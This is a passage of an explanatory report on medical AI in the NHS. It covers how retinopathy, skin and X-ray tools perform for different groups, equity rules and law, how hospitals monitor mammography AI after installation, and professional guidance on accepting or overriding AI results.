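People with diabetes can lose their sight from retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. The NHS photographs their eyes regularly, and trained graders decide who needs specialist care. Software could check the photographs first, so that graders see only the ones it flags.

Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), invited 25 companies to have their software tested, and eight agreed. The tools analysed 1.2 million photographs from 202,886 visits to the North East London screening programme in 2021 and 2022. About 32% of the visits were by White patients, 17% by Black patients and 39% by South Asian patients. The software ran on a secure server, and the companies could not see the human grades used as the correct answers.

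The researchers calculated in advance that they needed about 200,000 visits to measure performance on the rarest and most serious disease with similar precision in the three main ethnic groups. Such a study is easier in diabetic eye screening than in breast screening because the disease is more common. About 12% of the visits showed retinopathy that needed referral, while 1.7% of women in AIMS had cancer.

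For the two more severe grades of disease, every tool had a sensitivity of at least 95.8%, and differences between population groups were typically under 2 percentage points. These results support Rudnicka and colleagues' conclusion that performance was equitable for these grades.

The results for all disease needing referral were less even. About three-quarters of these cases were mild retinopathy with signs of damage near the centre of the retina, which human graders also find hard to judge. The table leaves out photographs that the human graders considered too poor to grade:

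| Tool | Sensitivity, White patients | Sensitivity, Black patients | Flagged without needing referral, White patients | Flagged without needing referral, Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRISTi | 91.0% | 83.9% | 54.4% | 37.8% |
| EyeArt | 97.8% | 98.5% | 35.8% | 48.1% |
| Eyecheckup | 96.4% | 94.2% | 62.4% | 56.7% |
| MONA | 82.5% | 84.0% | 10.0% | 16.3% |
| NEC | 99.1% | 98.2% | 70.5% | 69.3% |
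| OphtAI | 92.4% | 87.4% | 25.2% | 26.7% |
| Remidio | 87.8% | 85.3% | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% | 80.3% | 32.5% | 23.6% |

For seven of the eight tools, sensitivity in South Asian patients was between the other two figures.

DRISTi and Retmarker flagged fewer Black patients whether or not they needed referral, which is the pattern an unsuitable threshold would produce. Lowering the threshold would find more of the missed disease but cause more false alarms. OphtAI missed more disease in Black patients without flagging fewer of those who did not need referral, so its problem is more likely to be in the model itself. EyeArt was equally sensitive in both groups but flagged many more Black patients unnecessarily. Some of the patients flagged without needing referral had mild retinopathy, so part of the difference in false alarms may reflect how common mild disease is in each group.

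A buyer who looks only at a tool's overall figure can miss such gaps. The NHS expects human graders to have a sensitivity above 85% for disease that needs referral. DRISTi's overall sensitivity was 87.2%, which would meet that standard, but its sensitivity for Black patients was 83.9%, with the whole confidence interval below 85%.

Age made a larger difference than ethnicity for some tools. MONA's sensitivity was 90.2% in people under 30 and 76.2% in those aged 75 or over. When the researchers included photographs that people had judged ungradable, sensitivity in the older group fell to 59.1%, because the software had cleared many of those patients. Cataracts and small pupils make older people's eyes harder to photograph. Human graders were also less accurate with older patients. Among people with active severe retinopathy, the first human grader correctly identified the need for referral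 in 99.4% of those under 30 and 91.7% of those aged 75 or over.

Few of the missed cases were urgent. Among 18,887 cases in which the patient needed referral but had good eyesight, each tool missed between 5 and 24 that required an urgent appointment. Sending everyone with poor eyesight to a human grader, whatever the software found, raised the tools' sensitivity to between 87% and 99%.

Seventeen companies did not take part in the study, and Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that some may have expected poor results, so the eight tested may be better than the market as a whole. The study also treated human graders' answers as correct, so it would not have revealed any tendency among the graders to overlook mild disease in one group.

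### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

Software trained mostly on pale skin may not recognise a cancer on dark skin, where colours and contrast differ. In 2022, Roxana Daneshjou of Stanford University and colleagues published a set of 656 photographs chosen to represent light and dark skin about equally. They tested three skin-lesion algorithms, and all three were less accurate on dark skin. Further training on the more varied photographs closed the gap, which suggests that the cause was a lack of examples. Dermatologists who judged the photographs also did worse on dark skin, which matters because developers often use dermatologists' opinions to label images.

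DERM was not among the three, so those results do not show how well it works. NICE added its safeguard for people with black or brown skin because data are lacking, not because there is evidence that the tool fails. The data will take a long time to collect because skin cancer is uncommon in people with dark skin. When they do get melanoma, it is more often on the palms, the soles or under a nail. DERM cannot assess nails, so it will not help patients whose melanoma is under a nail, even if it becomes more accurate on other parts of the body.

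The best-known evidence on chest X-rays comes from research models and American hospitals. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2021 that models trained on more than 700,000 X-rays wrongly labelled ill patients as healthy more often if they were female, Black, young or insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. Researchers at Imperial College London replied that the same pattern could arise without any fault in the model, from errors in the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports, and from differences between groups in how common each disease was. Their objection makes the size of the bias uncertain, but does not show that the models were fair.

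In the same journal in 2024, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found that developers could correct unfair results on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training data, but the correction often failed on X-rays from other hospitals. An NHS trust therefore cannot assume that a tool found to be fair elsewhere will be fair for its own patients.

### What developers and the NHS have to do

Much of the detailed advice on equity is voluntary. The legal duties are broad and do not specify how accurate a tool must be for each patient group.

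| Source | Whom it addresses | What it asks | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STANDING Together (2024) | People who create or use health datasets | Describe who is in the data and test performance in groups at risk | No |
| Independent review of equity in medical devices (2024) | Government, regulators, developers and the NHS | 18 recommendations, eight of them on AI | No |
| Equality Act 2010 | Public bodies, including NHS trusts | Consider the effects on people with protected characteristics | Yes |
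| NHS duty on health inequalities | NHS England and integrated care boards | Consider the need to reduce inequalities in access and outcomes | Yes |
| National Commission (2026) | Government and the MHRA | Treat equity as part of safety | No |

#### Recommendations on data

STANDING Together, an international project led from Birmingham, drew on more than 350 people in 58 countries and made 29 recommendations. Those who publish a dataset should state which groups it includes and leaves out, how they recorded characteristics such as ethnicity, and what errors the labels may contain. Developers who use the data should identify the groups at risk of harm, report results for each and explain what they will do about any gaps. A hospital could then find out, before buying a tool, whether the developer had tested it on patients like its own.

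The government set up the independent review in 2022, amid concern that devices such as pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, were less accurate for some ethnic groups. The review, chaired by Margaret Whitehead of the University of Liverpool, called for urgent action on AI to prevent harm to patients, according to the university's *Independent review of equity in medical devices*.

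HTN's *Department of Health and Social Care shares recommendations to support equity* (2024) reports that the review recommended that developers design products with people from diverse groups, and proposed an academy to teach everyone involved about equity in AI devices. The review's tenth recommendation, reproduced by Healthcare Leader, is for openness about the diversity, completeness and accuracy of data at every stage, including the ethnicity of people in validation studies and later monitoring. By that standard, a developer should disclose gaps like the one in AIMS's ethnicity records.

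Patient Safety Learning notes that the government published a response alongside the final report. But medical device law still does not specifically require manufacturers to report accuracy by ethnic group. In September 2026, the NHS Race and Health Observatory was still calling for the NHS to build racial equity into its use of AI and to involve diverse communities early (*Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI*, 2026).

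#### Legal duties

The Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Scotland and Wales, places a public sector equality duty on NHS trusts. A trust must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The protected characteristics include age, sex, race and disability. The duty concerns how the trust reaches its decision, so a trust could comply and still choose a tool that works less well for some patients, if it had properly considered the effect on them. A separate part of the Act prohibits any practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can show that the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

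A 2020 case about police facial recognition suggests what due regard may involve. The Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the duty because the force had not taken reasonable steps to check whether its software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of responsibility. An NHS trust whose supplier will not provide results by ethnic group could face a similar argument.

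The Act does not cover every inequality in this section, because neither deprivation nor breast density is a protected characteristic. The separate duty on health inequalities partly fills the gap. It requires NHS England and integrated care boards, which plan local services, to have due regard to reducing inequalities in access to care and in its results (Probert, Owolabi and colleagues, 2025, *Healthcare Inequalities Improvement Programme and NHS Race and Health Observatory (RHO)*).

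Individual trusts are responsible for much of this work. The health minister Zubir Ahmed told Parliament in January 2026 that the government had not carried out a central equality impact assessment of the growing use of AI in the NHS, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Trusts choose their own tools, and the government expects them to ensure that access is safe and equitable. But a trust can rarely determine alone whether a tool works equally well for all patients. At the AIMS rate, a breast screening service with 25,000 women a year, a tenth of them Black, would find about 19 screen-detected cancers in Black women annually. It would need about eight years to reach the minimum that Kelly and colleagues recommend. Pooling results nationally, with ethnicity properly recorded, would be far more useful than separate assessments by every trust.

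The National Commission's report describes health equity as a critical aspect of safety and performance, according to HTN. If the MHRA adopted that principle in its rules, responsibility for producing the evidence could shift to manufacturers. They might have to show that a tool performs adequately in each relevant group before selling it, and a gap discovered later would count as a safety problem. Regulators would also have to decide how to handle groups too small to give a precise result. A strict requirement for every group could keep useful tools off the market for years, while a loose one would allow a finding of "no notable difference" to be treated as proof that a tool works equally well.

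### When a tool helps some groups less than others

Suppose that human readers find 800 of every 1,000 cancers in each of two groups. With a new tool, they find 900 in group A and 840 in group B. Detection has improved in both groups, but the readers now find 60 more cancers per 1,000 in group A than in group B.

Rejecting the tool would restore equality but leave 140 more cancers undetected. The 2024 review, as quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, warns against this kind of "levelling down". It argues that developers confuse equity with equal performance and ignore differences in need. On that view, patients' outcomes matter more than whether a tool performs equally well for each group. If group B is already diagnosed later and dies more often, even an equal improvement in both groups would leave that more serious inequality in place.

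In this example, exempting group B from the tool would mean missing 40 cancers that the tool would have helped to find. NICE's rule for DERM carries a similar risk. A clinician's review protects people with black or brown skin if the software is less accurate for them, but if it is just as accurate, they will have waited longer for no benefit. The rule is reasonable while the accuracy is unknown, and it makes collecting the missing data more urgent.

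Setting a separate threshold for each group could help if the tool simply gives one group lower scores. This is straightforward for different makes of scanner but much harder for ethnicity, because records are incomplete, broad categories such as "Asian" cover very different populations, and treating patients differently by race could be unlawful. The review also criticised earlier "race correction" factors that relied on mistaken assumptions about biological differences. Lowering the threshold for everyone avoids these problems but produces more false alarms.

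In the example, it is better to use the tool for both groups, give group B extra protection such as a second human reader, and require the developer to narrow the gap by an agreed date. If the tool made group B worse off than before, say by reducing the cancers found from 800 to 780, a higher average would not justify the loss. The service should then keep its existing method for that group until the tool improves.

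For most small groups in breast screening, nobody yet knows which of these situations applies. The AIMS result for women of mixed ethnicity is compatible with both no difference and a loss of 16 cancers in every 100. A service that adopts a tool on such evidence should keep a human safeguard for everyone while it collects more data.

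## How does a hospital know that a tool still works after installation?

A hospital can learn within days whether an AI tool is receiving every image and whether it is flagging an unusual number of patients, but it takes months or years to learn whether the tool has begun to miss more cancers. Simple counts revealed the main early problems in two British evaluations of breast screening software. In London, Google's tool flagged two to three times as many women as the first human reader. In Aberdeen, an IT fault prevented the images of 4,992 women from reaching the software.

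The law makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring their devices after sale. But hospitals hold most of the data, and they have no legal duty to report problems to the regulator.

### Why performance changes

When the National Commission published its report, the MHRA explained the need for continuous monitoring partly by saying that AI systems learn and adapt in use. The mammogram tools in London and Aberdeen did not learn in use, yet their results still changed, because the images, patients and staff around them had changed. The common causes are:

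- **New scanners:** a newer machine can produce images with different sharpness, contrast or noise from those the developer used to tune the tool.
- **Scanner software updates:** an update can change how the same machine processes its images, or how much radiation it uses.
- **Different patients:** if a service falls behind with its invitations, women arrive later and more of them have cancer.
- **New versions of the AI:** an update may improve the tool for some cancers and not for others, as happened in Norway.
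- **Changes in use:** staff may come to rely on the tool more, or stop taking its flags seriously.

Mammography machines across the UK are set up differently. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 UK machines in 2023 and early 2024. The machines included seven models, and each model ran between two and seven versions of its software. Siemens machines used between 80% and 150% of the standard X-ray dose, and all five services with Fujifilm machines processed their images differently. The audit tested no AI tools, so it cannot show how many of these differences matter, but a threshold that works at one hospital may not suit another. In Switzerland, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested one commercial tool on images from three machines and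 found large differences in performance.

### The software update in Aberdeen

An earlier study in Aberdeen showed how much a single update can matter. Researchers ran a previous version of Mia, the tool later used in GEMINI, on stored mammograms from 55,916 women screened between 2016 and 2019. At the manufacturer's standard threshold, the tool flagged 48% of the women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5%. The mammograms came from a model of Hologic machine on which nobody had evaluated Mia before.

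The manufacturer then set a local threshold, and the researchers noticed that the tool's flag rate had jumped on four machines at different times. Each jump coincided with an update to that machine's software. The tool flagged 8% to 13% of women a month before the update and 24% to 39% afterwards, while the first human reader's accuracy barely changed. Using a separate threshold for each software version lowered the overall flag rate to 13%.

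At a service that screens 500 women a week, a jump in the share of women flagged from 10% to 30% means 150 flags to review instead of 50, which staff would soon notice. An update that lowered the tool's scores would be more dangerous. The tool would miss more cancers, but staff might mistake the change for an improvement because fewer women would be flagged and arbitrators would have less work.

### The live phase of AIMS

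From November 2023 to February 2024, Google's tool analysed new mammograms at 12 sites of two London screening services. Its results did not affect anyone's care. Kelly and colleagues analysed 9,266 cases, including those of 73 women whose cancer the services found at that screen.

The researchers had set the first operating points using mammograms from about 2016, and they reviewed those points after roughly two weeks. They wanted the tool to flag at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader, and the predicted number of arbitrations to stay below 2.5 times the number without AI.

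| Share of women flagged | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, first operating point | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, after the reset | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

After the reset, the first service narrowly met the 2-point target. At the second service, the tool still flagged more than twice as many women as the first reader did.

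This was distribution shift, and the threshold appears to have been the main problem. The tool still gave a breast with cancer a higher score than a healthy one about 98% of the time, the same as on the old images. That figure is based on only 73 cancers, all of which the service had found, so it doesn't measure whether the tool had become worse at finding cancers that people miss. Kelly and colleagues expect a new threshold to correct moderate shifts, but think a large change in how machines produce images may require retraining.

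The researchers attribute the shift to changes in the eight years between the two sets of images: newer machines had come into use, and human readers, especially at the second service, had become better at clearing healthy women. More recent images would have helped, but researchers can confirm that a woman was healthy only after her next screen three years later. A service can therefore check its flag rate on this month's images, but it needs much older ones to measure accuracy fully.

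The researchers had to reset the threshold using the flag rate alone, because they did not yet know which women had cancer. If flags have risen because more of the women attending have cancer, raising the threshold will cause the tool to miss some of those women. Comparing the tool with the first reader offers some protection, since a human reader should also recall more women when cancer is more common.

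### GEMINI's technical faults

The largest fault in GEMINI was in the hospital's IT, not the AI. According to de Vries and colleagues, an old coding error caused mammographers' computer sessions to time out after 30 minutes of inactivity, and the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those who should have been included, never reached the software. Cancer detection and recall rates were almost the same in women affected and unaffected by the fault, so it probably did not distort the study's results.

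Of the examinations that went to the software, 1,260 (10.4%) were outside its permitted use. Together, the two problems left more than a third of eligible women without an AI result.

Two people read every mammogram anyway, so nobody lost a second opinion. In a service that had replaced its second readers with AI, the IT fault alone would have created about 160 unplanned human readings a week. Such a service needs enough trained readers in reserve to cover a failure, which reduces the staff time that AI can save.

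The manufacturer had also recommended recalibrating the tool before the study began. Time and governance constraints prevented this, so the team used thresholds based on the earlier Aberdeen data. The tool flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation or a software update on the mammography machines may explain the difference. It is too large to be sampling error alone, but the patients may have differed, and the earlier study used an older version of Mia.

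The GEMINI team postponed all changes to the mammography machines until the study was over. This made the results more reliable, but a hospital cannot put off updates indefinitely. The study therefore provides little evidence of how the tool would perform after normal maintenance.

### A workable monitoring routine

The problems in London and Aberdeen suggest what a screening service should record for each examination:

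- the machine, its software version and its image-processing settings
- the version of the AI, its operating point, its score and the areas it marked, or the reason it gave no result
- the first reader's opinion, any arbitration, the final decision and the reason for any override
- the woman's age and ethnicity, and whether this was her first screen
- any later diagnosis of cancer

Some of these measures are available almost at once, while others take years:

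| Measure | When it is available | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Images sent, analysed and rejected | Same day | IT faults and images the tool cannot read |
| Share of women flagged, by machine | Days to weeks | A change in the images, the patients or the tool |
| Overrides and arbitrations | Days to weeks | A change in how often staff and the tool disagree |
| Cancers found at the screen | Weeks to about three months | Which of these cancers the tool flagged or missed |
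| Interval cancers | Up to three years | Cancers that the whole service missed |
| Next-round cancers | About three years | Cancers that the tool might have flagged earlier |

Comparing images sent with results received each day would have exposed the Aberdeen fault early. In London, the tool typically returned a result within 18 minutes of the screen, while the first human reading took about two days, so staff could notice a failed connection before anyone had read the images.

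Smaller changes take longer to confirm. If a service screens 500 women a week and its tool normally flags 6.7% of them, chance alone can move the weekly figure by about 2 percentage points in either direction, and the four-week figure by about 1 point. A jump like Aberdeen's would be obvious in a week, but a slow rise could take a month or more to confirm.

Missed cancers are harder still to monitor. The same service would find just under 50 cancers every three months. If the tool's detection rate fell from 91% to 85%, it would miss about three more of them, which could easily be due to chance. Comparing ethnic groups takes even more data. Kelly and colleagues found that two months of results from both London services were not enough to check fairness, and suggest combining results over longer, overlapping periods.

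Services should therefore check the tool after every known change instead of waiting for its results to drift. If possible, they should update one mammography machine first and compare its flag rate with the others'. The staggered updates in Aberdeen made the cause of the jumps easy to identify. Hospitals also test the machines with phantoms, objects that imitate breast tissue, and de Vries and colleagues suggest that realistic ones could help check AI. Mackenzie and colleagues warn that some updates cannot be reversed, so the screening service, its medical physicists and the machine's manufacturer need to discuss them beforehand.

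Other tools need different checks. A hospital can compare a fracture tool's results with the radiology reports that arrive days or weeks later. If DERM discharges patients without a clinician's review, the hospital has no clinician's diagnosis to compare with the tool's, so it would have to review a random sample of those patients or search their later records for skin cancers.

#### Who may change a threshold

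No single reader should be able to change the operating point. A reader tired of false alarms might raise it without knowing how many cancers the tool would then miss. Mia's manufacturer provides six fixed settings and checks them against local data before the tool goes live. In a routine service, the supplier could propose a change, the lead clinician could approve it, and the hospital's clinical safety officer could update the safety case. The service should record the date of each change and the reason for it. Because the tool scores every examination, staff can work out how many women the old setting would have flagged, as Kelly and colleagues did in London.

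Few services could set a reliable threshold alone. In the earlier Aberdeen study, the manufacturer used about 16,000 examinations to set one, including those of 200 women with cancer. A service that screens 25,000 women a year takes about a year to find 200 cancers.

### Why a steady override rate does not prove safety

The override rate is easy to measure, and a sudden change deserves investigation. But the rate can stay the same while patients become less safe, because it depends on both the tool's errors and clinicians' ability to notice them.

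Suppose a tool misses 11 of every 100 cancers and readers catch 71% of those, as the NHS readers in the Nottingham experiment did without AI. The readers override the tool's all-clear for about 8 women with cancer, and 3 cancers go undetected. Later, the tool gets worse and misses 20 of every 100. The readers have come to rely on it and catch only 39% of its misses, as the Nottingham readers did when they could see the AI's marks. They still override the all-clear for about 8 women with cancer, but 12 cancers go undetected.

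Even a large change of this kind would be hard to see in the total number of overrides, because most overrides in breast screening reject the tool's flags on healthy women. In the London arbitration study, readers overruled about 2,400 flags, so a few more or fewer cancers among the women the tool cleared would not visibly change the total. Services should count overrides of flags separately from overrides of all-clears.

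A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, because the tool may have improved or the readers may have stopped questioning it. Later diagnoses and test cases with known answers can help distinguish between the two.

### What the law requires of manufacturers

Great Britain tightened its rules on post-market surveillance, the monitoring of devices after sale, on 16 June 2025. *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2024) places most of the duties on manufacturers. It covers devices placed on the market or put into service from that date, so a tool a hospital installed earlier may not be covered.

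Each manufacturer must have a plan for collecting and analysing data throughout the life of its device. The plan must include indicators, threshold values and a statistical method for recognising a significant rise in incidents. An incident can be a decline in performance or a wrong result from a diagnostic device that informs a treatment decision.

A manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. The 15-day limit used to be 30 days for some incidents, according to a summary of the changes by the MHRA (2025). These limits give little protection against missed cancers, because up to three years may pass before anyone discovers the error.

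Regular safety reports depend on the device's class:

| Class | First report due within | Updated at least every |
|---|---|---|
| I | 3 years | 3 years |
| IIa | 2 years | 2 years |
| IIb and III | 1 year | 1 year |

Manufacturers of devices above Class I must send these reports to their approved body, so manufacturers of self-declared Class I software also have the lightest reporting duties.

Every tool misses some cancers, so the duty to report trends is especially relevant to AI. Manufacturers must tell the MHRA about a significant rise in the frequency or severity of incidents if the rise could seriously alter the balance of risks and benefits. For tests on samples such as blood, they must also report any significant rise in wrong results above the rate stated in the instructions. This second duty does not apply to software that reads scans, although a rise in wrong results is the problem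 a screening service would most want to know about.

### What hospitals and clinicians are expected to report

Hospitals and clinicians can report device problems through the Yellow Card scheme. MHRA guidance for organisations that use devices calls reporting essential but "not legally required". MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme* covers device reports from England, Wales and Northern Ireland, while NHS staff in Scotland use a separate system.

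Staff may not realise that a wrong AI result counts as a reportable problem, though the MHRA examples quoted in Pulse include false positives, false negatives and poor calibration. The MHRA's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents involving software* explains that the harm is usually indirect, because it results from a decision someone made using the software's output. If a radiologist agrees with a tool and both miss a cancer, the hospital may record a human error and never report the software. The MHRA told Pulse that it had found no reports in its Yellow Card database about AI scribes, which write up consultations, but under-reporting could explain that.

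Professional guidance also gives clinicians a part in monitoring. European radiologists have agreed recommendations on this, according to the trade article *Post Market Surveillance for AI in Medical Imaging*. Manufacturers remain mainly responsible in law, but radiologists and their departments monitor performance, report incidents and give the manufacturer clinical feedback. They are often the only people who can see both the tool's result and the patient's final diagnosis.

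### What the National Commission wants to change

The National Commission recommended monitoring AI devices continuously throughout their working lives. HTN reports that it also called for more regular performance reports, a process for manufacturers to disclose declining performance, and improvements to the Yellow Card scheme. Some 65% of those who answered its call for evidence thought more needed to be done on post-market surveillance.

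The Commission wants contracts to state which risk controls are the manufacturer's responsibility and which are the hospital's. For a mammogram tool, a contract could require the supplier to announce updates and the hospital to share how often the tool flags scans and what patients are later diagnosed with. This would address the main weakness of the current rules, which require manufacturers to collect performance data but may leave them relying on hospitals' goodwill to get it. The Commission also proposed a readiness toolbox to help hospitals judge whether they can use a particular product safely.

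Monitoring could also make updates easier. In March 2026, the commissioners agreed to consider building surveillance into predetermined change control plans, according to their *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting* (2026). Under such a plan, a manufacturer might reset a threshold within agreed limits when the flag rate rose, then show the regulator the results.

Haris Shuaib of Newton's Tree, which monitors AI tools in NHS hospitals, told the MHRA that performance can change once a tool is in routine use. His company would benefit from a monitoring requirement, but the results from London and Aberdeen support his claim.

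### Do hospitals have the staff and data?

Most hospitals could probably count failures and flags, but few could measure changes in a tool's accuracy without help. The *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes* record a discussion of healthcare providers' ability to monitor devices and the state of their digital systems.

Breast screening has better follow-up than most NHS services, but its systems were not ready for AI when Kelly and colleagues studied them. Eight of the nine services they interviewed relied on paper to manage image reading, and the national screening software could not automatically record AI results. Chest X-ray services may be even less ready, because many trusts in the AI Diagnostic Fund lacked the data to monitor their tools.

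Monitoring also takes time from staff the NHS is short of. Someone has to investigate changes in the flag rate, review missed cancers and talk to the supplier. The workload savings reported by AIMS and GEMINI cover image reading but not this work. Mackenzie and colleagues add that medical physics departments generally do little routine testing of image processing, so checking it before each update would be a new task for many.

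Hospitals and a national team could divide the work. Each hospital would check daily that images are reaching the tool, and weekly how many patients it flags on each scanner. The national team would combine patients' later diagnoses from all hospitals using the same product, which would reveal a fall in sensitivity years before one hospital could detect it alone. Kelly and colleagues also favour central oversight, particularly for fairness. Local checks would still be necessary because national averages could hide a fault on one hospital's scanners.

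## What does published guidance tell clinicians to do when they accept or override AI?

NHS and professional bodies let clinicians accept or override an AI result, provided they check it first and take responsibility for the decision. NHS Resolution also wants them to record their reasons. None of the main bodies has published a rule on how much weight to give a tool that is more accurate than its user or how long a check should take. Outside screening, these bodies also let clinicians judge when they need a second opinion.

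### Who issues the guidance, and whom it binds

The GMC's standards carry the most force for an individual doctor, because a serious breach can put the doctor's registration at risk. *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* applies the GMC's existing standards to AI instead of adding new ones. These standards bind doctors, physician associates and anaesthesia associates throughout the UK. The Health and Care Professions Council regulates the radiographers who read many of the NHS's mammograms and X-rays, so the GMC's standards don't bind them.

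The GMC has had few occasions to apply its standards to AI. It received eight AI-related complaints about doctors in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning. It closed six of the 2025 complaints without a full investigation.

In September 2026, NHS Resolution published non-binding guidance for the NHS organisations in England whose negligence claims it handles. It goes into more detail than the other bodies on what records hospitals should keep, because it has to defend claims.

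The Royal College of Radiologists has two final documents for UK hospital departments. *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) covers choosing a tool through to putting it into routine use, and *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) covers what happens afterwards. The college describes the first as minimum standards but cannot enforce them. In 2026 it consulted on a draft about fitting AI into reporting systems, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*. AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. releases guidance on integrating AI into radiology workflow* describes the earlier edition that the draft would replace.

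The Royal College of Physicians set out a policy view in January 2026. Its recommendations are not binding and are mostly for the government and the NHS.

NHS England's recent publications on AI mostly concern software other than diagnostic tools. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), from the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), lists five NHS England items, three about AI scribes and two general. The list is meant for GPs, so it may leave out documents for hospital specialists. NHS England's safety standard DCB0160 requires each hospital to assess the risks of its own tools, so a clinician's most specific instructions on overriding AI may come from a local protocol.

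#### Breast screening

PHE Screening's *Advice for NHS breast screening services on the use of AI* (February 2021) told services to use AI only in research. It told any service planning such research to seek approval from its regional commissioners, contact the regional quality assurance team and obtain the agreement of a research advisory committee. The government later withdrew the *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (May 2021) in favour of the UK National Screening Committee's evidence review and position statement. The committee's *Use of AI in breast cancer screening* says the evidence is insufficient to recommend AI for classifying mammograms.

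Readers who use AI in breast screening today therefore mostly follow a research protocol, such as EDITH's.

### Six points compared

| | NHS Resolution | GMC | Royal College of Radiologists | Royal College of Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the output | Always, before a clinical decision | Use professional judgement | Interpret the image first, then view the AI result | Choose whether to agree; don't just defer |
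| Recording reasons | For following or overriding | Nothing specific to AI | Track disagreements; no rule for single cases | Nothing specific |
| Knowing the tool's limits | Train staff on them | Work within your competence | Learn its error rates and weak spots | Understand how it works and its possible biases |
| Telling the patient | Where required | Discuss its use, limits and alternatives | Prepare staff to answer questions | Be open about AI use |
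| Reporting faults | To the MHRA; possible claims to NHS Resolution | Doctors must report safety incidents | Yellow Card, hospital system, learning meetings | Collect incidents and share the lessons |
| Training | Provide it and keep records | Keep up to date | Before use, with practice at overriding | Add AI to curricula and later training |

The four bodies agree that a clinician should not simply defer to the software. They differ mainly in how much instruction they give on applying that principle.

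#### Checking

The Royal College of Radiologists gives the most practical advice. It tells departments to train users to interpret each image before they look at the AI result, and suggests hiding the result until they click to see it. It says training should include cases in which the software found something hard to spot, raised a false alarm or missed a finding. Other hospital staff may be able to open the images before the formal report is ready, so the college wants them to know that an AI finding is provisional until a trained reporter has validated it.

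The college's 2026 draft partly conflicts with this advice because it calls for radiologists' worklists to include AI findings, such as "fracture" or "haemorrhage", so that they can sort cases by them. A radiologist using such a list would see the AI's finding before opening the image. The final version could avoid this by showing only the urgency of each case, although even that would be a hint. The draft would also have the AI finish its analysis before a radiologist starts reading, but this need not cause a problem because the result can be hidden at first, as the draft recommends for trainees.

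NHS Resolution adds that clinicians must be able to interpret an AI recommendation, as they would the output of any other tool. It doesn't define "interpret", so it is unclear whether the unexplained boxes that the London arbitrators saw would meet this requirement.

#### Recording

Hospitals are responsible for some of the records that NHS Resolution wants: which tool and version they were using at any given time, what they allowed staff to use it for, how they trained staff and who could change a monitoring threshold. Radiation safety regulations already require part of this. Since October 2024, according to the Royal College of Radiologists, they have required providers to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation, including the current version and the year of its installation. A year is too vague to establish which version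 analysed a particular patient's X-ray, so a hospital following NHS Resolution's advice needs a more precise log.

NHS Resolution says clinicians should document "any reasons for following or overriding AI recommendations". This could mean writing a reason for every image, including the many on which the clinician and the software agree, or only when there was something to decide. NHS Resolution does not specify which, and it does not supply a form. A reasonable approach would be for the computer to log every AI result automatically, and for the clinician to add a reason after disagreeing with the software or changing their mind because of it.

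#### Telling the patient

The GMC considers it important for doctors to discuss the use of new technology with patients, including its uncertainties and the alternatives. This is straightforward in a skin clinic but harder for a radiologist, who may never meet the patient. The GP who requested the X-ray may not know that the hospital uses AI, and the radiographer who takes it may not be a GMC registrant. Nobody has settled which of the three should discuss the AI with the patient.

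NHS Resolution asks for less, only notification "where required" and a record of consent if consent is the hospital's lawful basis for using the AI. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that, in evidence to the National Commission, the public wanted consent and clarity, while professionals wanted a proportionate approach. The Commission chose the professionals' wording, recommending a proportionate way to keep patients informed, according to the MHRA. For a chest X-ray that a radiologist reads anyway, a sentence in the appointment letter might be proportionate. Patients have a stronger claim to a proper explanation beforehand if software could discharge them without a clinician's review.

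None of the four bodies specifies whether to tell a patient that the clinician and the software disagreed.

#### Reporting faults

Hospitals have no legal duty to report device problems to the MHRA, but doctors have a professional duty to do so. Paragraph 73 of the GMC's *Good medical practice* requires them to report incidents involving medical devices, expressly including software, that put or could put someone's safety at risk. The Royal College of Radiologists advises reporting through both the Yellow Card scheme and the hospital's own incident system, rather than leaving it to the supplier. It also wants departments to discuss AI errors at the regular meetings where radiologists learn from mistakes.

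What counts as an incident is less clear. The college's definition includes events that almost caused an injury or that affected a patient's diagnosis. If an AI tool misses a tumour and the radiologist finds it, one doctor might consider that a near miss and another might consider it routine. The RCGP told the National Commission that frontline clinicians need clearer guidance on what an AI safety incident is and when to report it. Reporting every disagreement would be impractical, because clinicians and the software differed on 30% of X-rays in the LungIMPACT trial.

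For routine cases, the radiologists' college suggests monitoring the rate of disagreement with the AI. In its example, disagreements about collapsed lungs rise from 3% to 8% over two successive audits, and the department reviews those cases and monitors the tool more closely until it finds the cause. With 100 cases in each audit, that rise could easily be chance, but with 300 in each it probably would not be.

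### One chest X-ray, two disagreements

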